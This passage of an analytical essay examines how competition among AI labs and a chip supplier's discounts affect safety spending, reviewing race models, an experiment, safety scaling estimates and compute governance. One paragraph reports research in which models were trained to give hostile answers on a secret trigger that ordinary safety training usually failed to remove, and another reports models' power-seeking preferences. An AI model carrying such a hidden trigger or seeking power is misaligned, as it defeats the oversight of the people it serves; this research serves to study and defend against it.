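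The most important difference is how the supplier gains from competition among its customers. A PC maker needed one main processor for each computer it sold, however fierce the competition. Intel profited from closer competition because computers became cheaper and more people bought them. Labs buy chips for research and training before they have sold anything, and a lab that fears losing its lead may buy more of them even if its number of users stays the same. The contest models depend on this response, which none of these older cases tests.

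## Do closer races reduce spending on safety?

In most models of AI races, labs become less careful as the number of competitors grows. The fourth premise is the narrower claim that labs do less for safety when the gap between them is small. This claim has weaker support because it depends on what a leader would do with a longer lead. It also applies mainly to catastrophes that would hurt people outside the market, since customers can punish a lab for everyday faults.

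### A race in which caution costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how a race to build the first powerful AI could lead teams to neglect safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e, the teams' "enmity", measures how much they mind losing.

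Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second team would have to set its safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Cutting corners to overtake the leader is therefore not worthwhile as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, because that is the highest level that keeps the second team from trying. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5, its safety level is 0.5. If a supplier helps the second team narrow the gap by 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 70%. The fourth premise is therefore true in this model.

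In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the probability of disaster also depends on the number of teams and on what they know. The table gives this probability when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous partly because they make it closer. When all capabilities are public, the average gap between the best team and the second-best is μ/(n + 1). With μ = 2, that is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. More teams do not make the race more dangerous when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

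Knowledge increases the danger in this model because a team that knows it is weak, or that another team is close, has a reason to cut corners on safety. Frontier labs are probably closest to the last row of the table, since they can test each other's released models, though not unreleased ones.

However, the leader in this model can use its lead only to improve safety. A real lab could also use it to win customers or get further ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any precaution slows a team down, and that teams choose their safety levels once and cannot react to one another.

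### Speed or safety from one budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe but delays its arrival. They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

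In the model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, it expects to lose but races anyway. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a catastrophe is worth −60 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, winning has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36. If the chance is 70%, the expected value of winning falls to −12, but letting a competitor win has an expected value of −42. The firm would rather nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather build it first. In an article published by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda uses this reasoning to explain why the heads of AI companies warn about AI while racing to build it.

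Larger budgets for all firms always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When that number is below a critical level, larger budgets make a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, because firms can afford more safety along with more speed. Above that level, larger budgets make a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. This finding is about larger budgets for every firm, so cheaper compute for a single lab could have a different effect.

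The result about fragmentation bears on a chip supplier's help mainly when the lab that receives it would otherwise have left the race.

### 18 months or 69

Racing can also make AI less safe even if the share of resources spent on safety stays the same, by leaving less time for safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates this effect during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three racing labs put 50% of their compute into making AI more capable and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate in the model, so the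 slower labs finish with almost four times as much of it.

Each extra month of delay lowers the danger, but a racing lab accepts the delay only if the danger falls by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the contest's sensitivity to a month's lead, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is r, or 0.25%. The threshold is lower under a common rule because the odds of winning the prize don't change if all three labs delay, while a lab that delays alone lowers its own odds and removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together.

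The 18 months are an assumption taken, like the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. The 50% research share is also an assumption, and the paper sets κ to the value that makes racing labs choose it. The 69 months and the 6% are results that depend on these inputs.

The paper also divides the extra danger into the part caused by the contest for the prize and the part caused by each lab ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. These two causes multiply each other, so the share attributed to each depends on which one the calculation removes first.

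| Contest's share of the extra danger | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ can explain why labs would race as fast as the paper assumes. The paper cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate is 5 to 10%, but argues that its own figure should be higher because it applies only if a fast takeoff occurs. Someone who thinks even a fast takeoff would be fairly safe would still have to reject the calibration.

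All three labs are equally advanced in these results, but the same payoff formula also gives the effect of a gap. The next table shows the percentage by which better odds raise a lab's expected payoff if it arrives a month earlier. The higher value of κ is from the earlier example, where a four-month lead gave odds of about 4 to 1.

| Sensitivity to a lead | All three labs level | Leader, one year ahead | The two labs behind |
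|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.075 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| κ = 0.35 | 11.7% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

With the paper's own value of κ, even a one-year lead barely weakens the incentive to hurry, so how close the race is matters little. It matters a great deal if leads are more decisive, which is why the fourth premise is most plausible in a race where a small lead nearly always wins.

The number of labs matters even at the lower value. Two racing labs take 27.7 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four take 14.6 months, with an 81% chance. An extra lab is assumed to add no danger if all labs keep the same pace, so the increase in risk comes entirely from faster racing.

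This model fixes racing labs' safety spending at 5% of their compute, so it can't show whether competition lowers that share. The paper also tests higher shares. When every lab must spend 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. Safety budgets alone don't show this increase in speed.

### When a leader waits

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk rises as capability gets further ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises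 and shrink at rate β as its competitor's rises.

The number λ summarises how dangerous it is to race. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing flat out forever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. Between these values, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, only racing is stable when λ is below 0.5, and only restraint is stable when λ is above 1.

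In this model, the laggard runs at full speed, while the leader may pause until either safety research or the laggard catches up. Once the firms are level and the danger has passed, both advance at the speed of safety research. A close race then results from the leader's caution. If the laggard slowed down, the leader would have less reason to wait, so helping the laggard could in principle make a pause more likely. But if safety research is far behind, the leader never pauses.

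Small differences in earnings can determine whether the leader races. In one example where both outcomes are stable, a leader facing a rival that never slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. It therefore races, although the difference is only 1.5% and both firms would be better off if they slowed down together.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before the other notices. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, knowing the other teams' capabilities generally reduces safety. Each team in that model makes a single choice, so it can use the information only to decide when to skimp on safety. Firms that can respond to one another can also use it to check that the other is still holding back.

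*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its model, firms may deploy AI as fast as they can even when they expect this to leave them worse off, and raising the harm from a shared catastrophe does not slow them down. The winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, whereas a lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model only raises profits while it lasts. Labs' caution may therefore depend on whether they believe the race will have a final winner.

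### An experiment with 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race to develop a technology. The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs, each as a competing company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100.

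The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked losing everything they had earned. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% version later.

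Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the most robust was that players reacted to each other. For a player who was level with the opponent and had last chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Similarly, one lab's shortcuts on safety could lead other labs to take shortcuts, whether or not the race is close.

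Falling behind also seemed to make players less careful, but the evidence is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was not statistically significant in another version that left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). The coefficients also imply that the effect vanished or slightly reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

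The game's rules may explain some of this effect. Only winners and tied players risked a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more in every round. But an accident could ruin an AI lab even when it is behind. The experiment also left out harm to other people. Every participant faced one competitor, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without competition.

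### What happens when a laggard catches up

If falling behind makes labs careless, a supplier that helps a laggard may make it more careful, but may also make the leader less careful by shrinking its lead. Suppose level players choose Unsafe half the time. With the coefficient from the first version of the analysis, a player two steps ahead would choose it 36% of the time and a player two steps behind 64%. If the laggard catches up, both choose it 50% of the time, so the average stays at 50% and the risk is only spread more evenly.

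Whether this makes the world safer depends on whose carelessness is more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter, so anything that puts pressure on the leader increases the risk. The most capable system may well be the most dangerous in reality too. If the leader's choices count twice as much as the laggard's in the example above, the average risk level rises from 45% to 50%. But if a lagging lab can build a system capable of causing a catastrophe only a few months after the leader does, its precautions matter just as much, and relieving the pressure on it could help.

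The labs' attitudes to risk may matter more than either effect. In these models, competitors are equally willing to take risks. But a careful lab that catches up with a reckless leader gains influence over customers and industry practice, whereas a careful leader may have to hurry if a reckless lab catches up. A supplier that chooses whom to help on commercial grounds has no particular reason to choose the careful lab.

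### When competition pays for safety

Competition can increase spending on preventing ordinary faults. In Tsoy's economic model, competing firms build on another company's AI model and pay for its everyday mistakes. A firm that trains its version to make fewer mistakes lowers its costs and can take sales from its competitors, so it invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

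In Tsoy's formulas for two equal firms, a firm's own gain from fewer mistakes is 2/(2 − γ) times the industry's gain, where γ again measures how similar the products are. The ratio is 1.33 for moderately similar products (γ = 0.5) and 1.82 for nearly identical ones (γ = 0.9). If doubling the amount of safety training halves the cost of mistakes, the firms invest about 15% more in safety training than is best for the industry in the first case and about 35% more in the second.

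However, adding competitors can reduce each firm's investment in safety, because each has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of safety training. At γ = 0.5, each firm invests about 17% less in a market of five firms than in a market of two. Tsoy's firms are also equally strong, so this result, like those on fragmentation, concerns the number of competitors and the similarity of their products, not how far the leader is ahead.

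Customers may also reward reliability directly. A bank that wants an AI agent to handle payments will pay more for one that follows instructions and does not leak data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should produce considerable safety investment for many kinds of accident, but adds that this investment is hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Training a model to follow instructions improves both safety and quality, so a lab's published safety budget could rise or fall just because the lab changed what it counted.

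### Harm that customers do not pay for

This mechanism works only if customers can notice a fault and switch to a competitor. They can compare how often two chatbots give wrong answers, but they can't tell which lab is less likely to cause a catastrophe that has never happened. Most victims of such a catastrophe would not be customers, and their losses could far exceed what the lab could pay.

Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and reduces the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to the world. But the shareholders of a lab worth $850 billion can lose no more than that, so it is worth only $0.85 billion to them. If they consider only profit, they will not pay for it.

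A lab with no competitors would make the same calculation, so closer competition did not create this problem. But competition makes delay riskier. If the precaution also delays the next model by a month, a lab with a competitor close behind may lose its lead, while a lab two years ahead loses little besides a month's sales. A trailing lab's progress can therefore lead the leader to drop a precaution it was barely willing to take, but doesn't affect precautions the leader would have rejected anyway.

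*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that frontier AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks, even if competition makes them careful about many other risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment, because the failures that lead to catastrophe also cause smaller accidents that a company can pay for.

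### What labs are known to do

There is little direct evidence on safety spending, because labs do not publish safety budgets that outsiders could compare with each other or with the capability gaps between labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that safety receives 5% of compute.

Published policies show that labs have not abandoned safety as the race has tightened. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Raman and colleagues found that the leading models were converging over roughly the same period. But most of these measures were voluntary, and a written plan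 shows little about how much a lab spends to carry it out or whether the lab would stick to it if that meant losing its lead.

Other evidence suggests that competition does put pressure on safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories don't show that the companies would have taken longer with a bigger lead.

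The labs' leaders describe the pressure themselves. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several competing companies supported the idea. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's prospectus makes clear that it will not slow down on its own. The prospectus also presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its competitors without such AI. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, which may be partly because a prospectus is meant to attract investors.

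These statements fit the premise, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that labs want to go fast for their own reasons and blame their competitors. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita makes the related point that companies may support common rules out of self-interest, because such rules free them from the pressure to keep up.

### A narrower premise

The fourth premise is plausible for catastrophic risks but too broad. It is true only if the leader would spend extra time on safety and the prize depends heavily on small differences in timing. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for today's labs. For everyday faults, closer races may increase spending on safety, because labs with similar products have more reason to compete on reliability.

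The case that the number of labs matters is stronger than the case that the closeness of the race does. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, keeping a third lab in the race raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If the number does matter, a supplier would do the most harm by rescuing a lab that was about to give up, and much less by helping a secure lab close a gap of a few months. Most of Nvidia's support has gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were in little danger of leaving the race, so it probably affects safety more by speeding up the race than by making it closer.

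## What cheaper compute for one lab does to safety

Nvidia's support makes compute cheaper or easier to get for particular labs. Whether that makes AI safer depends largely on how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this by having someone who cares only about safety set the price of compute for each lab. A seller that cares about profit would often rather help the lab that this person would not.

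### Performance, safety and the trade-off between them

Each lab buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance, Xₚ, and safety, Xₛ. Its performance p and its safety s are then

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ.

B and A are the lab's productivity in the two kinds of work. The exponents β and α determine how quickly results grow with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute doubles the result.

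The last parameter, θ (theta), is the safety-performance trade-off, or how much more a system costs to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the lab spends more on safety. If θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

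A lab's chance of winning, q, is its share of the labs' total performance, as in the earlier lottery model. Its safety measure, s, is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 4 means it has a 4/5 probability of not causing one.

Jensen and colleagues calculate the risk of disaster in two ways. In their base case, every lab can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so the probability of a safe outcome is the product of each lab's probability of not causing one. In the alternative, only the winner can cause a disaster. With two evenly matched labs that each have s = 4, the probability of a safe outcome is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% in the base case and 80% in the alternative.

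The prize is worth 1, and a disaster costs each lab d. A lab's expected payoff is

σᵢ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xₛ + Xₚ),

where σ is the overall probability of a safe outcome and σᵢ is the probability of one if lab i wins. Under the first rule the two are equal. Each lab chooses Xₛ and Xₚ to make its payoff as large as possible, given what the other labs choose.

### One price for every lab

If the labs are identical, a higher price of compute makes them safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Under this condition, performance outruns safety when a lab expands both kinds of work equally. Multiplying both inputs by c multiplies s by

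c^(α − θβ).

If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If compute then becomes cheap enough that a lab uses four times as much for each purpose, its performance doubles. At θ = 0.5, s rises by a factor of 1.41, and a lab that started with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster now has an 85% chance. At θ = 1.5, s falls to 0.71 times its original value, and the same lab's chance drops from 80% to 74%.

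The threshold stayed the same when Jensen and colleagues let labs choose how to split new compute between the two uses, so that a lab facing a steep trade-off could put more of it into safety.

### A discount for one lab

A large enough discount for a single lab can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants, provided that the labs themselves lose something in a disaster. The other labs can then hardly compete, so the favoured lab no longer has to worry about performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller discount may make a disaster more likely. In the example Jensen and colleagues plot, unless θ is low, safety first declines as one lab's price falls and recovers only when the price gets much lower.

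*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, adds that a small lead can be especially dangerous because the lab that is behind may find it worthwhile to give up safety to catch up. A supplier that helps one of two evenly matched labs get slightly ahead may therefore do more harm than one that leaves them even.

Jensen and colleagues studied moderate discounts by comparing two labs, one twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance. A subsidised lab paid half price for compute. When the trade-off was fairly strong, the safest policy was to subsidise only the more productive lab. This relieved some of the pressure on the likely winner, whereas a discount for the laggard brought the labs closer together and encouraged both to cut corners. When the trade-off was very strong, the safest policy was to subsidise neither lab.

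The answer can reverse when θ is low. Both labs are then willing to invest in safety, but if the leader gets further ahead, the laggard invests less in safety to keep up. If every lab can cause a disaster, subsidising the laggard is therefore better than subsidising the leader. If only the winner can cause one, the laggard's lower investment in safety matters less, and subsidising the leader is better whenever θ is above −1.

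These results support the fear that helping laggards makes AI less safe, but only for some kinds of risk. They also matter for judging Nvidia's support for OpenAI, because when the trade-off is fairly strong, helping a leader is less dangerous than giving the same help to a laggard.

### Helping the more careful lab

In the model, giving a compute discount to the lab that cares most about safety can make the race less safe overall. The discount puts pressure on its competitor, which responds by taking more risks, and the careful lab may not be able to make up for that. If the less careful lab gets the discount instead, it can take slightly fewer risks, while the careful lab won't sacrifice much safety to keep up.

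Jensen and colleagues define a careful lab as one that believes safety is expensive, meaning it thinks A is low. In one example, the true value of A is 10, which the careful lab knows, but its competitor believes A is higher. If the competitor is only somewhat too optimistic, subsidising the competitor can be safer. If the competitor thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful lab is always better, but only when the winner alone can cause a disaster.

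Under a second definition, the careful lab expects to lose more from a disaster. In one example its loss was twice the other lab's, and subsidising the less careful lab was safer at every plotted value of θ. Making safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive turned the careful lab into the better choice at high values of θ.

A lab in this model values safety only because a disaster would make it lose the prize and bear the damages. Jensen and colleagues note that a lab that cared purely about safety would behave differently.

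### A seller that wants profit

Jensen and colleagues do not examine what a profit-seeking supplier would do with the same prices, so the answer below is an inference from their equations.

Each lab buys compute for both purposes until one more dollar's worth adds only a dollar to its expected payoff. Under the rule that every lab can cause a disaster, adding these two conditions together at θ = α/β shows that each lab spends β × σ × q × (1 − q). With two labs, the supplier's revenue is

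R = 2 × β × σ × q × (1 − q).

As in the earlier contest models, the supplier's revenue is highest when the odds are even. This model adds σ, the chance that no disaster destroys the prize. Labs pay more when σ is higher, so the supplier also gains when AI is safer. But this effect is limited. The supplier would prefer odds of 80 to 20 to an even race only if σ were more than 56% higher at those odds, which is impossible if σ is already above 64% in the even race.

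The next table applies the equations to a leader that is twice as productive as the laggard (B = 2 and B = 1), with α = β = 0.5, A = 10, d = 1 and an ordinary price of r = 1. It gives revenue as a fraction of the prize.

| Case | Result | No discount | Leader pays half | Laggard pays half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0, any lab can cause a disaster | Chance of a safe outcome | 58.1% | 61.6% | 62.1% |
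| | Supplier's revenue | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.349 |
| θ = 1, any lab can cause a disaster | Chance of a safe outcome | 81.2% | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| | Supplier's revenue | 0.195 | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| θ = 0, only the winner can cause one | Chance of a safe outcome | 75.7% | 79.6% | 77.5% |
| | Supplier's revenue | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.364 |

(Safety is higher at θ = 1 than at θ = 0 only because performance is below 1 in these units, so comparisons make sense within a case and not between cases.)

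In all three cases, the supplier earns the most revenue by giving the discount to the laggard. A price setter who wanted safety would do the same in the first case, where there is no trade-off and even a losing lab can cause a disaster, but would favour the leader in the other two. Safety and profit conflict most over the very large discount that makes disaster unlikely. No profit-seeking supplier would offer it, because the labs' spending falls towards zero as the favoured lab's chance of winning approaches certainty.

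The supplier might not offer the laggard a discount either. If a chip costs a quarter of its ordinary price to make, selling to the laggard at half price lowers the supplier's profit by 10 to 14% in these examples, because the extra chips cost more to make than the discount adds in revenue. The same discount was profitable in the earlier lottery, where performance grew in proportion to compute and the gap between the labs was larger. With diminishing returns, discounted chips close less of the gap. The conflict with safety is therefore more likely to matter when the supplier has a cheaper way to help the laggard, such as moving it to the front of the queue.

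The safety differences are also small where the trade-off is strong. At θ = 1, choosing the laggard over the leader raises the chance of disaster by only 1.4 percentage points. The examples also don't resemble real budgets. Their labs devote between about half and three-quarters of their compute to safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The table can therefore indicate the direction of the supplier's interest, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the size of the danger.

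According to Jensen's summary, changing prices alone does not look "especially promising", and discounts for labs that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The equations support this. At θ = 1, halving the price of all compute for both labs leaves the chance of a safe outcome at 81.2%. Halving only the price of safety compute raises it to 83.8%, a larger increase than a discount for either lab alone would produce. However, the safety discount would cost the supplier about a sixth of its profit, and a lab could claim it and use the chips for something else. The discount would therefore require labs to regularly disclose how they use their compute and independent auditors to check the figures, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

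### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues obtained their results numerically rather than by proof, because the equations are too complicated to solve in general. A computer program starts from a guess, lets each lab respond to the others' latest choices, and repeats this until no lab wants to change. The researchers tested each claim at many combinations of parameters and accepted it if it held at all of them. They call the claims robust observations about the model, but exceptions could exist at combinations they didn't test.

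The model assumes that no lab can enter or leave the race. This matters most for large discounts, because in reality giving one lab a large discount might make a lagging rival quit. The supplier would then lose a customer, and if every lab can cause a disaster, there would be one fewer source of danger. The assumption also excludes cases in which the supplier rescues a lab that would otherwise have quit.

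The prize is also fixed, so it does not grow with capability. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that if labs value better performance for its own sake, even an enormous discount may not make the favoured lab safe, because it would keep spending on performance after its competitors had dropped out. A prize that grew with capability would also give the supplier more reason to favour the leader. The two price setters might then choose the same lab, but the safety-minded one would gain less from it.

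The model treats compute as the only input, although labs also need researchers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the number of researchers stays the same, β is 0.45, close to the value in the examples. But as AI does more of the research, compute also supplies the labour, and β approaches 1. With α still at 0.5, the threshold α/β would fall from 1.1 to 0.5, so cheaper compute would reduce safety in more cases. If AI speeds up safety research just as much, α rises too and the threshold stays near 1.

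### Later models

Economists have since added time and other uses of compute to such models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* doesn't include chip prices. In its model, safety knowledge depends on how much time passes and what share of compute goes to safety, not on the amount of compute. Labs would learn at half the ordinary rate even with no compute dedicated to safety. By the paper's formula, doubling every lab's compute would shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to 14.4 and leave the labs with 20% less safety knowledge at the end of it. Cheaper compute for everyone therefore has the same effect as in Jensen and colleagues' model when θ is high. This result depends on the assumption that more compute doesn't speed up safety research unless safety's share of compute also rises, which is debatable if AI systems do much of that research.

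A lab can also use cheaper chips to serve customers, a use that Jensen and colleagues leave out. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. In the baseline, taking it from customers, with more of it early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. But Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In a lab like that, most of a discount would probably go to research and development.

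Tsoy comes closest to modelling a profit-seeking seller, but assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. This leaves out the trade-off between safety and usefulness that Jensen and colleagues' results depend on.

### Does safety work keep up as models grow?

The most important unknown is whether θ is above or below α/β. Jensen and colleagues had little evidence either way. They cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that language models trained to be helpful and ones trained to be harmless improve similarly as they get larger, which suggests that safety may keep pace.

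More direct measurements now exist, though for much smaller models than the frontier labs use. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates how the compute needed to meet a fixed safety target grows with model size. In Jensen and colleagues' equations, a lab that wants to keep s constant must increase Xₛ in proportion to Xₚ^(θβ/α). This exponent is below 1 exactly when θ is below α/β. If Canale's exponents measure θβ/α, a value below 1 means that cheaper compute for all labs should make them safer.

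| Problem to correct | Models | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers fooled by adversarial inputs | Pythia, up to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

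With an exponent of 0.60, ten times as much compute for performance requires only four times as much for safety. For the Pythia classifiers, the compute needed to meet the target fell from about 0.3% of the original training compute to 0.03% as the models grew.

The advantage seems to shrink at larger sizes. For false answers and risky preferences, Canale's exploratory estimates of the exponent at 72 billion parameters are 1.15 and 0.99, both very uncertain. Near that size, safety work may only just keep pace. The figures also exclude the resources needed to find the problems, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

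A fifth test is more worrying for catastrophic risks, which may well come from behaviour that a lab doesn't know about. Canale trained models to give a hostile answer whenever a secret trigger appeared, then tried to remove this behaviour with ordinary safety training. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove it at every model size. When the training didn't include the trigger, the behaviour remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The artificial setup may have made removal harder, but the result suggests that more compute does little for safety if a lab doesn't know what to look for.

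Cheaper compute can also help attackers. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that when a defender doubles the compute it uses to train a model to resist attacks, an attacker can keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own compute. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. Canale's estimate for the Pythia classifiers holds the attacker's strength fixed, so it probably understates what a lab must spend if lower chip prices benefit both sides.

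Labs can also use compute for safety after training, by letting a model do more work before it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can make a model much harder to manipulate if it has been trained to apply security rules. The paper also cites work by Wu and colleagues in which the extra compute increased the danger when models acted on their own or exposed their reasoning. The sign of θ may therefore differ between a chatbot and an autonomous agent, even if both run on the same chips.

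## Governing AI through the chip supplier

Jensen and colleagues imagined a price setter who cares only about safety, but in practice Nvidia sets the price of most chips. A government that wants to influence the labs through their chips therefore needs either Nvidia's cooperation or a way to compel it. Nvidia opposed most proposed controls until late 2026, when a smuggling scandal made opposition harder to sustain. Nearly all of these controls concern China, and none governs how Nvidia divides its chips among American labs.

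### Why chips make a good chokepoint

Chokepoint governance means steering AI development by controlling an input that only a few firms supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for it. Frontier models need chips, data and algorithms, but people can copy data and algorithms easily and in secret. Chips are detectable in large numbers because the data centres that house them need power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide. They are also excludable, meaning a seller can keep a particular buyer from getting them. Regulators can count them, which allows rules such as "no more than 10,000 H100 equivalents without a licence". Few firms can make the chips or the machines that produce them.

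Managing the race between labs through chip sales is harder than keeping chips out of a country. To keep chips out of a country, the seller only has to recognise a forbidden buyer, but every lab is a lawful customer, so someone has to decide how many chips each should get. A rule that bound only Nvidia would miss Google DeepMind, which trains on TPUs, and much of the computing power Anthropic buys. A rule for TSMC would cover TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's chips, but TSMC is in Taiwan and often can't know which lab will use a chip.

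### Bans on sales

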